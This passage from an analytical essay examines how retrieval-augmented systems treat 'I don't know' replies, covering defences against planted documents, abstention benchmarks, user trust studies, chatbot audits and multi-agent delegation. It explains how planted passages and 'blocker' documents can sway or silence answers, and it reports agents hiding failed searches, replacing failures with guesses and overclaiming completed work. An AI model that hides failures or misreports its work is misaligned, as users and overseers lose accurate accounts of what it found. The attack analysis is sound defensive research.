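| Llama 3.2 3B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
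| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG outperformed RobustRAG in every column, and without an attack it was at least about as accurate as the single prompt. Its advantage was smallest with GPT-4o-mini when the planted document ranked first, because ties then favour the attacker. Both defences discard abstentions, so the comparison does not show how much discarding contributes to either result.

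### "Merely a convenience"

Shen and colleagues' algorithm assumes that every honest document is relevant to the question. Some honest documents in their search results were irrelevant, so they told the model to reply "I don't know" when a document lacked the information, and removed those documents before building the graph. They describe this filter as "merely a convenience" that makes irrelevant documents less likely to form the largest set.

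The filter's importance depends on whether the smaller model would find a contradiction between "I don't know" and "1932". If it found none, the six abstentions in the bridge example would be consistent with either date. The set with the three 1932 documents would have nine members and the set with 1923 would have seven, so the system would still choose the 1932 set, but the final prompt would contain six irrelevant documents. If the model did find a contradiction, the six abstentions would form the largest set. The final prompt would then contain no document that gives the date, and the system would have to abstain or answer from memory.

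Telling the model to answer from every document would not avoid the problem. Its guesses from irrelevant documents might contradict one another, or several might agree on the same wrong date and form a large consistent set. The filter therefore helps protect the combined answer as well as saving effort.

In their sensitivity tests, Shen and colleagues vary the contradiction model, its threshold, its error rate and the sampling of documents, but not the filter. A run without the filter would show how much it matters.

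### One in ten becomes one in four

An attacker who plants one of ten passages controls one in ten replies. If five honest passages yield "I do not know" and the program discards those replies, the attacker controls one in five of the rest. The share rises to one in four if six are discarded and to one in two if eight are.

This matters for Shen and colleagues' main theorem, which requires that the attacker corrupt at most one fifth of the documents and that the contradiction model's error rates stay below certain limits. Under these conditions, the chance of a planted document entering the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. Shen and colleagues count only relevant documents. A search that returns one planted document, six irrelevant ones and three that give honest answers therefore exceeds the one-fifth limit, although only a tenth of the original results were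 planted.

The theorem is of little use for ten documents because it applies only when the number of documents is large enough, and one step of the proof gives fifteen as an example. A stronger result holds if the contradiction model makes no mistakes. The method then selects exactly the honest documents, however many there are in total, as long as fewer than half are planted. It would therefore exclude one planted document among four, but with one among two, the choice would depend on the search ranking.

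Shen and colleagues simulated small numbers of documents with an imperfect contradiction model. They assumed that the model wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs as contradictory and misses either 20% or 40% of the contradictions between an honest document and a planted one. With ten relevant documents, the chance that any of the largest sets included a planted document stayed near zero until about three were planted.

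The same assumptions give a much worse result for three honest documents and one planted one. The planted document has about a 16% chance of belonging to a largest set if the model misses 20% of the contradictions, and about a 41% chance if it misses 40%. Many of these cases are ties, which a low-ranked planted document would usually lose.

Such small numbers may be common. In Shen and colleagues' search results, the right answer appeared word for word in only 26% of the documents for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. If the model answered only from such documents, nine honest documents would yield about two or three answers on average, and one planted document would supply roughly 26% to 37% of the remaining answers. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a document can give the answer in other words and the top ten should be better than the average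 search result. The defence lost at most 6.4 points in the table above, so it can work well even outside the theorem's limits.

A version for larger searches retrieves 50 documents, draws 20 random samples of two and looks for the largest consistent set of samples. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be drawn, and the first has about 10% of the total weight, so a planted document in first place appears in about 19% of the samples. If relevant documents hold 26% of the remaining weight, about 37% of the samples contain a relevant document and no planted one, and the model abstains on the other 44%. Discarding those abstentions raises the planted document's share of the samples from 19% to 34%.

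In Shen and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, the selected documents included a planted document for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked 50th. Accuracy at those ranks was 55.2%, 69.0% and 71.8%. Shen and colleagues note that a planted document at the top carries substantial weight, especially after the filter has removed irrelevant documents, and that drawing more samples then helps little. The method relies on search engines being good at keeping malicious pages out of first place.

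The tests of ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG with several planted documents avoided the problem of abstentions by replacing every document that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it. With four of ten documents planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. The six honest documents all contained the answer, so they outnumbered the planted ones. In an ordinary search, perhaps two or three documents contain the answer, so four planted documents would usually be in the majority once the program discarded the abstentions.

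### Combining passages before the model answers

A defence can avoid this effect by combining the passages before the model answers, leaving no abstentions to discard. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts each retrieved passage into a vector and forms combinations of a fixed size. It treats each combination as a point and finds the one at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. It then averages the passage vectors in that combination, giving more weight to those that resemble the question, and passes the result to the language model.

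The method requires that more than half of the combinations contain no planted passage. If two of ten passages are planted, 28 of the 45 possible pairs (62%) are clean. Only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are clean, so these would not meet the condition.

Irrelevant passages count as clean, so the attacker's share does not grow when most passages lack the answer. But meeting the condition is then weak evidence that the system can answer. With nine irrelevant passages and one planted passage, 80% of the pairs are clean, although none contains the answer. The method might exclude the planted passage and give the model only irrelevant text.

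Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far planted passages can move the combined vector. This is a different kind of guarantee from certifiable accuracy, and it does not ensure a correct answer. "Everest is the highest mountain" and "Fuji is the highest mountain" may have similar vectors, so a small movement could still change the reply. Tan and colleagues say they do not assume a strict separation between clean and poisoned passages in the vector space, but their argument that the centre stays with the clean passages relies on an assumption of separability.

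With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly on MS-MARCO, a set of search questions, and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Tan and colleagues designed it to resist false statements rather than planted instructions. Their goal included a minimum accuracy, because a system that refused every question would never give the attacker's chosen answer.

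### Passages meant to cause a refusal

Some attackers want the system to give no answer, for example to hide a fact. Tan and colleagues describe how an attacker can insert a single "blocker" document that the search fetches for a particular question and that makes the system refuse to answer. This is a serious threat when all the passages share one prompt, because the refusal then applies to the whole question.

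When the model reads each passage separately, a blocker can make only one partial answer a refusal, and discarding removes that refusal. In the bridge example, if a blocker displaced one of the six passages that already yielded abstentions, there would still be six abstentions, and 1932 would win by three votes to one. If it displaced a passage that yielded 1932, there would be seven abstentions, and 1932 would still win by two votes to one. An attacker can still succeed by displacing every passage that contains the answer, but they would need to control much of the search result.

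The protection depends on recognising the refusal. If a planted passage leads the model to refuse in words other than "I don't know", RobustRAG counts the refusal as an answer and n rises by one. With α = 0.3, a keyword needs to appear only once among three answers from genuine passages, but a fourth reply raises the requirement to two. If only one passage gave the right date, RobustRAG would then discard that date. The certification procedure allows for this by checking the threshold both with and without a planted answer.

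Counting abstentions as votes restores some of blockers' power, because each blocker adds a vote for refusing. If ten honest passages produced five answers of 1932, four abstentions and one wrong answer from a misread irrelevant passage, 1932 would win. A blocker that displaced the misread passage would create a tie, and one that displaced a passage that produced 1932 would make abstention win. However, counting abstentions would stop a single planted answer from beating nine honest abstentions, whereas discarding them would let it win. A designer therefore has to decide whether a false answer or a forced refusal would do more harm.

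## When no passage contains the answer

A search can also return ten benign passages that all lack the answer. If the model abstains on every one, the program discards all ten replies and has none left to combine. The designer's handling of this case determines whether the system tells the user it found no answer or gives one from the model's memory.

### An empty list of answers

The published pseudocode for RobustRAG has no rule for when every reply is "I don't know". In that case, the keyword version counts zero answers, so its threshold is zero and its keyword list is empty. The program still prompts the model to answer the question using the provided keywords. This final prompt doesn't offer "I don't know" as a reply, although the prompt for single passages does. Similarly, the prompt that Xiang and colleagues used for writing biographies without retrieval offers "I don't know", but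 the one that supplies the surviving phrases doesn't.

In one example from Xiang and colleagues, Mistral 7B had to answer with an empty keyword list. The question was which organisation had recently suffered a cyberattack on its unclassified websites. Of five passages, one yielded the right answer, NATO, three yielded other answers and one yielded "I don't know". With four answers the threshold was 1.2, so no keyword was kept, and the model answered "NASA", which Xiang and colleagues label a random guess. The list was empty because the answers disagreed, but the final prompt would look the same if the model had abstained on all five passages.

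The probability version has a similar gap. If the model is at least 99% likely to abstain on each passage, the program has no probabilities to average, and the pseudocode does not define the result. If a programmer sets the average to zero, all tokens tie, and the tie rule selects the token the model would write without any passages, so the model answers from memory.

In ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues remove the documents that yield "I don't know" before they look for the largest consistent set. If this removes every document, the set is empty, and the last line of their algorithm has the model answer the question from that empty set. Neither system's pseudocode has a branch that returns "I do not know", but pseudocode often leaves out such cases and the working programs may handle them, so this does not prove that either system always answers.

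Falling back on memory does more harm on some questions than on others. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B correctly answered 30% of Xiang and colleagues' sample from Natural Questions but only 8% of RealtimeQA, which covers recent news. Llama 2 7B correctly answered 10% and 2%. Models probably do worse than these averages on questions for which the search finds nothing useful.

Other systems report that they found no answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) mentions Almanac, a clinical system that abstains when the retrieved evidence scores below a threshold. This should work well when the collection has nothing similar to the question, but less well when it has closely related passages that lack the needed fact. A program that discards "I do not know" answers could instead return a fixed message when no partial answers remain, which would take a line or two of code and no extra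 model call.

### One remaining answer

That check would not help if the model abstains on nine passages and gives an unsupported answer for the tenth. How often this happens depends on how reliably the model abstains on a single irrelevant passage. The first column of figures below comes from Hwang and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA. The other columns assume ten irrelevant passages and independent replies.

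| Model | Abstention rate per passage | All ten abstentions | Exactly one answer | Two or more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.8% | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B with filter | 91.2% | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini with filter | 96.8% | 72% | 24% | 4% |

The system would usually have an empty list only in the last row, and even there it would answer 28% of the questions for which it had no evidence. Real replies are not independent, so there are probably fewer cases with exactly one answer than the table shows. The model would also get some of the answers right from memory.

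If only one answer remains after the "I do not know" answers are discarded, it wins the vote, although in the ten-passage calculation it had only about a 13% chance of being right. The defences against planted passages don't prevent this. RobustRAG keeps that answer's keywords, and in ReliabilityRAG a lone document forms the largest consistent set.

### Questions about newer facts

DeclineCraft tests how often whole retrieval systems answer when the evidence is missing. The systems could search only the pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft as they stood on 31 March 2025. A language model wrote 700 questions from those pages and 300 from pages added to the wiki later, so those 300 questions have answers, but not in the documents available to the systems.

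One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Given those pages, Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8.

The questions are hard partly because each begins with a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains, that leads the search to familiar pages. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the question writer had used at least one of the five retrieved passages for the scenario. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, the average abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

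To make sure that the 300 questions were unanswerable, Thakur and colleagues had a second model compare each one with the older wiki, then reviewed them all by hand. They also asked the questions without retrieval to test whether the models had learned the newer pages in training. The best score was 19.8%, from a model whose published knowledge cutoff predates all of those pages, so lucky guesses based on older game rules seem the best explanation for its correct answers.

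Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. With one retrieval, the model received five passages in a single prompt. With repeated retrieval, it could request up to two more rounds if it judged the passages insufficient. In the prompts, they instructed the model to refuse if it could not find the answer in the passages or its own knowledge.

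### Two ways to count an abstention

Thakur and colleagues' strict rule counts a reply as an abstention only if it states that the model lacks the answer. Their lenient rule also counts premise denials, which are replies that the item or feature does not exist. The Qwen3 reply about copper horse armour is an abstention only under the lenient rule. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations.

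| Reply to an unanswerable question | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it lacks the answer (strict rule) | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denies that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Either of these (lenient rule) | 49.5% | 70.2% | 63.9% |
| Answers the question | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |

Under both rules, abstention rises with one retrieval and falls again with repeated retrieval, but the rise is 39 points under the strict rule and 21 under the lenient one. The choice of rule matters even more when comparing models. Under the strict rule, Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions after one retrieval, and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1%. Under the lenient rule, they abstained on 72.0% and 73.9%, respectively.

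Thakur and colleagues prefer the strict rule because a claim can be true even if the available pages do not mention it. If a program discards abstentions, a denial stays in the vote only if the program counts it as an answer. Counting denials as answers preserves correct ones, as in the bridge-collapse example, but a false denial about copper horse armour could then become the final answer. A support filter might help if it kept a denial only when the passage itself supported it.

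The rule for counting abstentions also affects whether reasoning appears to reduce them. Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench tests models without retrieval, including on questions whose answers changed after training. One of its main results is that models fine-tuned for reasoning abstain less. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models that can either reason at length or answer directly. Without retrieval, reasoning lowered the strict abstention rate by an average of 14 points. But more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rate under the lenient rule rose by 1.9 points.

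Denials probably don't explain the AbstentionBench result, because Kirichenko and colleagues' judge gives credit for questioning a premise. Their result may not carry over to systems with retrieval. When the DeclineCraft models had five passages, reasoning changed the strict rate by only 0.9 points on average, with large gains in some models and large losses in others.

### More passages, fewer abstentions

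Repeated retrieval significantly lowered the strict abstention rate in 30 of the 40 configurations and significantly raised it in none. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

In one example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked what types of Sulfur Cube exist. The Sulfur Cube is a creature from a later version of the game and has twelve types. Without retrieval, the model invented three types. With one retrieval, it abstained. After more rounds, it had found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same and listed three sizes.

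The extra text may cause the fall even without new search queries. Thakur and colleagues gave eight models different numbers of passages from a single search. The table shows the averages under the strict rule.

| Passages in the prompt | Abstentions, unanswerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
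| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Going from one passage to five lowers abstention by six points and raises accuracy by almost sixteen, a trade most designers would accept. From five to ten, the loss in abstention is closer in size to the gain in accuracy. Qwen3 32B is an exception to the pattern, as it abstained slightly more with ten passages than with one.

In another comparison, the average abstention rate across 11 models was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated retrieval. Something besides the number of passages may therefore contribute to the drop. In repeated retrieval, the search queries also change and the model judges whether its passages are sufficient. The experiment does not separate these effects.

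Better search doesn't solve the problem either. Adding query rewriting and a second model that reorders the results lowered the average abstention rate of 12 models from 54.7% to 49.8%. The rate fell in all 12, although few of the individual changes were significant. Better search may find more related pages that mislead models into answering.

### Questions that no search can answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a less favourable result for retrieval. They compared nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concern unknown facts, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others contain a false premise, such as that tigers lay eggs, or leave out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the user means. With the tool, the models could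 search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the published average for correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report this seven-point drop as 12.8%, which is the relative change. The nine models' separate results without search average 53.6% rather than 54.7%, so the drop may be closer to six points.

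More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The table shows the averages recalculated without that model.

| Unanswerable questions | Nine models, no search | Nine models, search | Without Hermes3-3B, no search | Without Hermes3-3B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
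| Missing detail | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |
| All three | 53.6% | 47.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

For the other eight models, search made almost no difference on questions with unknown answers, the category closest to a search that finds nothing. The losses were on questions with false premises and questions with missing details, at about four points in each category. The harm to abstention therefore looks real but small for most of these models.

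Models may abstain less often as they search more. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its abstention rate fell steadily, while its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches. This agrees with DeclineCraft's result for repeated retrieval.

### Why the first search has different effects

The two studies disagree mainly about the first search, and the biggest reason is probably that they use different questions. The wording of a question about the 2030 World Cup makes it clear that nobody knows the answer yet, so a model can recognise the problem without help, and search results can only distract it. The wording of the copper armour question doesn't show that the item is too new. Without retrieval, a model tends to guess or deny, but a page listing four other kinds of horse armour gives it a reason to stop.

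Without retrieval, the DeclineCraft models abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions under the strict rule, so they had more room to improve than Xie and colleagues' models, which already abstained on more than half.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Xie and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, includes essential caveats or indicates that the question is unanswerable. A reply that tigers do not lay eggs would presumably count, and it should, because the premise that they do is false. Their rule is closer to DeclineCraft's lenient one, under which the starting rates are similar, at 49.5% and about 54%. But retrieval raised abstention by 21 points in DeclineCraft under the lenient rule, so scoring cannot explain the whole difference.

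The wording of the prompts may also have helped retrieval in DeclineCraft. The model had to refuse by writing that it did not know the answer when it had no passages, but when it had them it could write that the provided context did not contain the answer. The second refusal may be easier for a model to produce. Thakur and colleagues did not test the two wordings separately.

The mix of models also matters, as the effect of Hermes3-3B shows. Xie and colleagues' nine models date from 2024 and 2025, while DeclineCraft includes several from 2026. However, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between release date and abstention under the strict rule. Model size made no significant difference either, although larger models were more accurate on the answerable questions.

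In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study whether the retrieved text alone is enough to answer a question, and what models do when it isn't. But as Thakur and colleagues point out, the questions in that study are answerable, so a model with insufficient text may still give the right answer from memory. Abstention is therefore only one of two acceptable replies, whereas an answer to any of DeclineCraft's 300 questions can be right only by luck.

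### From one prompt to ten

All these benchmarks test whole systems. Neither Thakur and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues discarded partial answers before combining them, so their results can't show how much discarding raises or lowers abstention. But the results show how often a model answers when its text lacks the necessary fact, and a model that reads passages separately can do this once per passage.

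Gemma 4 31B was among the best models at abstaining. It abstained on 82.7% of the unanswerable questions, whether the prompt contained one passage or five. A system that gave it the five passages separately and discarded the abstentions would abstain only when all five replies were abstentions. If the rate for the top passage held for all five and the replies were independent, that would happen on only 39% of the questions. If the model always abstained on either all five or none, the figure would stay at 82.7%. The actual figure is probably somewhere between, because the same unfamiliar item appears in every prompt, which likely makes the replies correlated.

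A stricter prompt would improve these figures. DeclineCraft's usual prompt lets the model use its own knowledge, but systems that read passages separately often restrict the model to the passage. Thakur and colleagues tested such a prompt on part of the benchmark, using nine configurations of six models and only the top passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. If a model read ten passages separately and its replies were independent, it would still give at least one unsupported answer for between 10% and 52% of such questions.

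The same prompt made the models decline 33% to 78% of the answerable questions. Many of these refusals were correct for the top passage, which was the one the question was based on only 46% of the time. In a system that discards refusals, they would do little harm as long as another passage held the answer.

Discarding could also remove useful evidence that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues report that models abstain more when the search results contain negative evidence, presumably text stating that a premise is false or that nobody knows the answer. A model reading such a passage alone might reply "The date is unknown". A detector could easily class this as an abstention, and the program would then discard it along with the replies to irrelevant passages. If another passage yielded a guessed date, the program would return that guess despite the evidence that the date is unknown.

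## What users and other programs lose when failure is not reported

When a system returns a guessed date without reporting that nine other passages gave no answer, the user cannot respond to the failure. A user who knew about it could search elsewhere, doubt the date, or conclude that the collection probably doesn't cover the subject. If the people who maintain the collection knew, they could add the missing document.

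Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks whether nurses may crush a tablet and give it through a feeding tube. The search returns ten passages from the hospital's guidelines. The model abstains on nine and answers "yes" from the tenth, which describes an older version of the drug. The new version releases the drug slowly, so crushing it could give the patient a full day's dose at once. A system that discards abstentions shows only "Yes". If it also showed that the model found no answer in nine passages, the pharmacist would have a reason to check the manufacturer's leaflet.

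The pharmacist might also conclude that the hospital has no guideline on the new version, but whether that is reasonable depends on why the search failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a guideline exists, and that a working search would find it nine times out of ten. If a working search finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%, but if the guideline server was down, the chance is still 50%. The pharmacist should therefore respond differently to "no answer found" and "could not look", but can't tell which one happened if the system reports neither.

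### Gaps in a document store

Unreported failures make it harder to maintain the documents a system relies on. For example, employees in a company's Lisbon office might keep asking its staff assistant how much parental leave part-time staff get. No document covers this, but a passage about the Madrid office leads the model to answer "16 weeks". A log of final answers shows a normal reply each time, so nobody learns that a page is missing. If the log also counted abstentions, it would show the same question recurring, with nine of the ten retrieved passages producing "I do not know".

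The assumptions of the earlier ten-passage calculation allow a rough estimate of how many gaps such a log could reveal. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions a month, and the store lacks the answer to 200 of them. The model abstains on 90% of passages when the store lacks the answer and on 66% when the store has it. The maintainer could review any of three lists.

| Questions on the list | Real gaps found, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 |
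|---|---|---|
| Ten abstentions, so no final answer | 70 | 13 |
| Nine or ten abstentions | 147 | 77 |
| Eight or more abstentions | 186 | 227 |

A maintainer who sees only the questions that got no final answer would miss 130 of the 200 gaps. Adding the questions with nine abstentions doubles the number of gaps found, but a third of the listed questions are then false alarms. Some of these false alarms may still be worth checking, because they can reveal a poor search or a badly divided document.

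### How people respond to stated doubt

A warning helps users only if they give it the right amount of weight. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person expressions such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in a language model and less likely to rely on it, according to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

The wording of an answer strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

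Such a strong reaction to a warning is useful only if the warning matches the evidence. In the ten-passage calculation, one answer with nine abstentions was probably wrong, but two matching answers with eight abstentions were probably right. A system that wrote "I'm not sure" whenever most passages led to abstentions would lead people to reject the answer in both cases.

Some warnings have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that showed people uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often overall, but no better at detecting its errors. Marking it once for the whole output made them less confident in their own final answers. Marking it for relations also lowered their confidence, yet they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the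 display as a substitute for checking.

Showing a source is not a safe replacement for reporting failure either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust in poorly supported answers. In the pharmacist's case, citing the guideline on the older drug might make the wrong "Yes" more convincing.

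People also accept answers that a model made up. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an AI persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

### The best case for hiding abstentions

Users dislike refusals, which is probably the strongest argument for discarding as many abstentions as possible. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. In the other groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were half right and half wrong. Some of these groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others were also told that the system had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

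People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Wrong answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals on a five-point satisfaction scale. The table gives the average satisfaction with refusals.

| | Two refusals in 18 replies | Four refusals in 18 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
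| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. This supports hiding "I do not know" replies for individual passages. If the system in the bridge example showed all six of these replies next to the date, users would probably find them annoying and soon stop reading the explanations.

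The experiment provides less evidence that refusals drive people away. Participants' overall rating of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again, did not differ significantly between the groups. Only participants who strongly disliked uncertainty gave a higher rating, by 0.41 points, to the system that never refused. But the typical session lasted under 17 minutes, and wrong answers had no consequences for participants. Someone who relied on the tool for weeks might find refusals more annoying or more useful than these participants did.

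People did not trust a system's remaining answers more when it refused to answer some questions. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users do not automatically take caution as a sign of good judgement. But half of the answers in every group were wrong, so the systems that refused were no more reliable when they did answer, and users had no reason to trust those answers more. A system that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust, but the experiment did not include one.

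### Audits of AI search tools

Public audits show what has happened as chatbots have come to refuse less often. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with false claims circulating online. Its monthly fail rate, as NewsGuard (2025) defined it that June, counted both replies that repeated a false claim and replies that gave no answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the two figures separately for ten leading chatbots. The first two rows below show these figures, and the other rows are derived from them.

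| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate | 49% | 35% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots' combined fail rate fell by 14 points, although they repeated false claims almost twice as often. Both changes happened because the chatbots stopped declining to answer, so they debunked more claims but also repeated more false ones. The combined rate does not show that the chatbots became worse for users who would rather have no answer than a false one.

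These figures do not show that discarding abstentions caused the change. NewsGuard tested the chatbots' replies, not how the chatbots combine passages, and it used different false claims in each edition. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives two other likely causes: AI companies had changed their chatbots to respond to more prompts and given them web access.

The rate has since fallen somewhat. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May, but its public summary gives no rate. Ordinary search may be no safer. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), search engines failed to challenge false narratives more often than chatbots did. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links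 on its first page offered only false information.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Tow Center wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that the tools were generally bad at declining questions they could not answer, and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones.

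The tools also failed in different ways. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined, according to MediaPost, so at least 119 of its wrong answers came without a warning. Microsoft Copilot declined more questions than it answered. A score based only on correct identifications would count Copilot's refusals and ChatGPT's errors the same, though only the refusals would prompt a user to look elsewhere. A traditional search engine usually displays a message when it finds no match for an exact quotation, according to the report on an earlier Tow Center test, also in the Columbia Journalism Review.

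A tool can also fail because it never searches. After the US attack on Caracas in January 2026, one chatbot replied that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Two days after the attack, Tow Center researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A user who sees only the denial cannot tell whether the tool searched and found nothing or never searched.

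In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%. The study's companion toolkit lists refusing legitimate news questions and sounding overconfident as separate faults. It also lists inaccurate claims about whether a source is available, so even a reported failure can be wrong.

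### Failures lost between programs

In agent systems, another program often reads a model's reply. A lead agent divides a task among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own prompts, and combines what they return. *Context Cartography* (2026) describes an architecture in which sub-agents choose what to return and condense it, and users have no setting to control either step. A sub-agent can omit the fact that a search failed during either step.

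Suppose a lead agent has to find out whether a company faces any lawsuits and assigns each of five sub-agents a court register to search. One register requires a login, and the sub-agent returns "no cases found" instead of reporting that it could not search. The lead agent writes "no pending lawsuits", which does not show that one register went unsearched, and a later program uses that sentence to set the company's credit rating. If each sub-agent has a 10% chance of failing this way, the chance that all five registers were searched is only 59%.

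In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how well such systems recover from failed page visits. They tested four models on simple facts, such as the publication years of books and countries' economic growth. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, a lead agent without web access sent questions to sub-agents and saw only their final replies. Under forced delegation, the lead agent had to delegate every question, and under optional delegation it could also answer from memory. The table gives the share of correct answers. "Newer facts" are those that appeared after the models' training data ended.

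| | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, older facts | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| All questions, newer facts | 75% | 66% | 64% |
| A website refused access | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| A page had no readable text | 60% | 50% | 45% |

When a website refused access, the single agent was about 20 points more accurate than the delegating systems, a larger gap than on either full set of questions. The single agent could detect which page had failed and try another. A lead agent had no record of the failure unless the sub-agent reported it, and sometimes repeated the request, which was blocked again. Unreported failures may not explain the whole gap, however, because the delegating systems may have met blocked pages on harder questions than the single agent did.

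Telling the sub-agents to report inaccessible pages had mixed results. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% with forced delegation and from 43% to 51% with optional delegation. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% and from 70% to 62%, respectively. Each figure comes from 30 prompts and has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so both the gains and the losses could be due to chance. The instruction did not solve the problem for GPT-5, whose accuracy remained far below the single agent's 89%.

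A sub-agent can also replace a failure with a guess. In one case, GPT-5, acting as lead agent, had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, but asked a sub-agent about a film of that name. The novel appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent then guessed 1913. The lead agent, which could not distinguish this reply from the result of a successful search, adopted the guess.

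Better reporting does not help if the report is wrong or the lead agent ignores it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 types of failure, two of which apply here. In the first, an agent concludes that it lacks an ability because one tool refused a request, although another method would have worked. This is equivalent to a false abstention. In the second, an agent has all the facts it needs to notice a contradiction in its own record but fails to notice it.

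Agents also often fail to disclose in their final report that their work is incomplete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review collections of files with planted defects. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent or a sub-agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file. The table groups 1,140 runs by coverage and by what the final report disclosed.

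| Run | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
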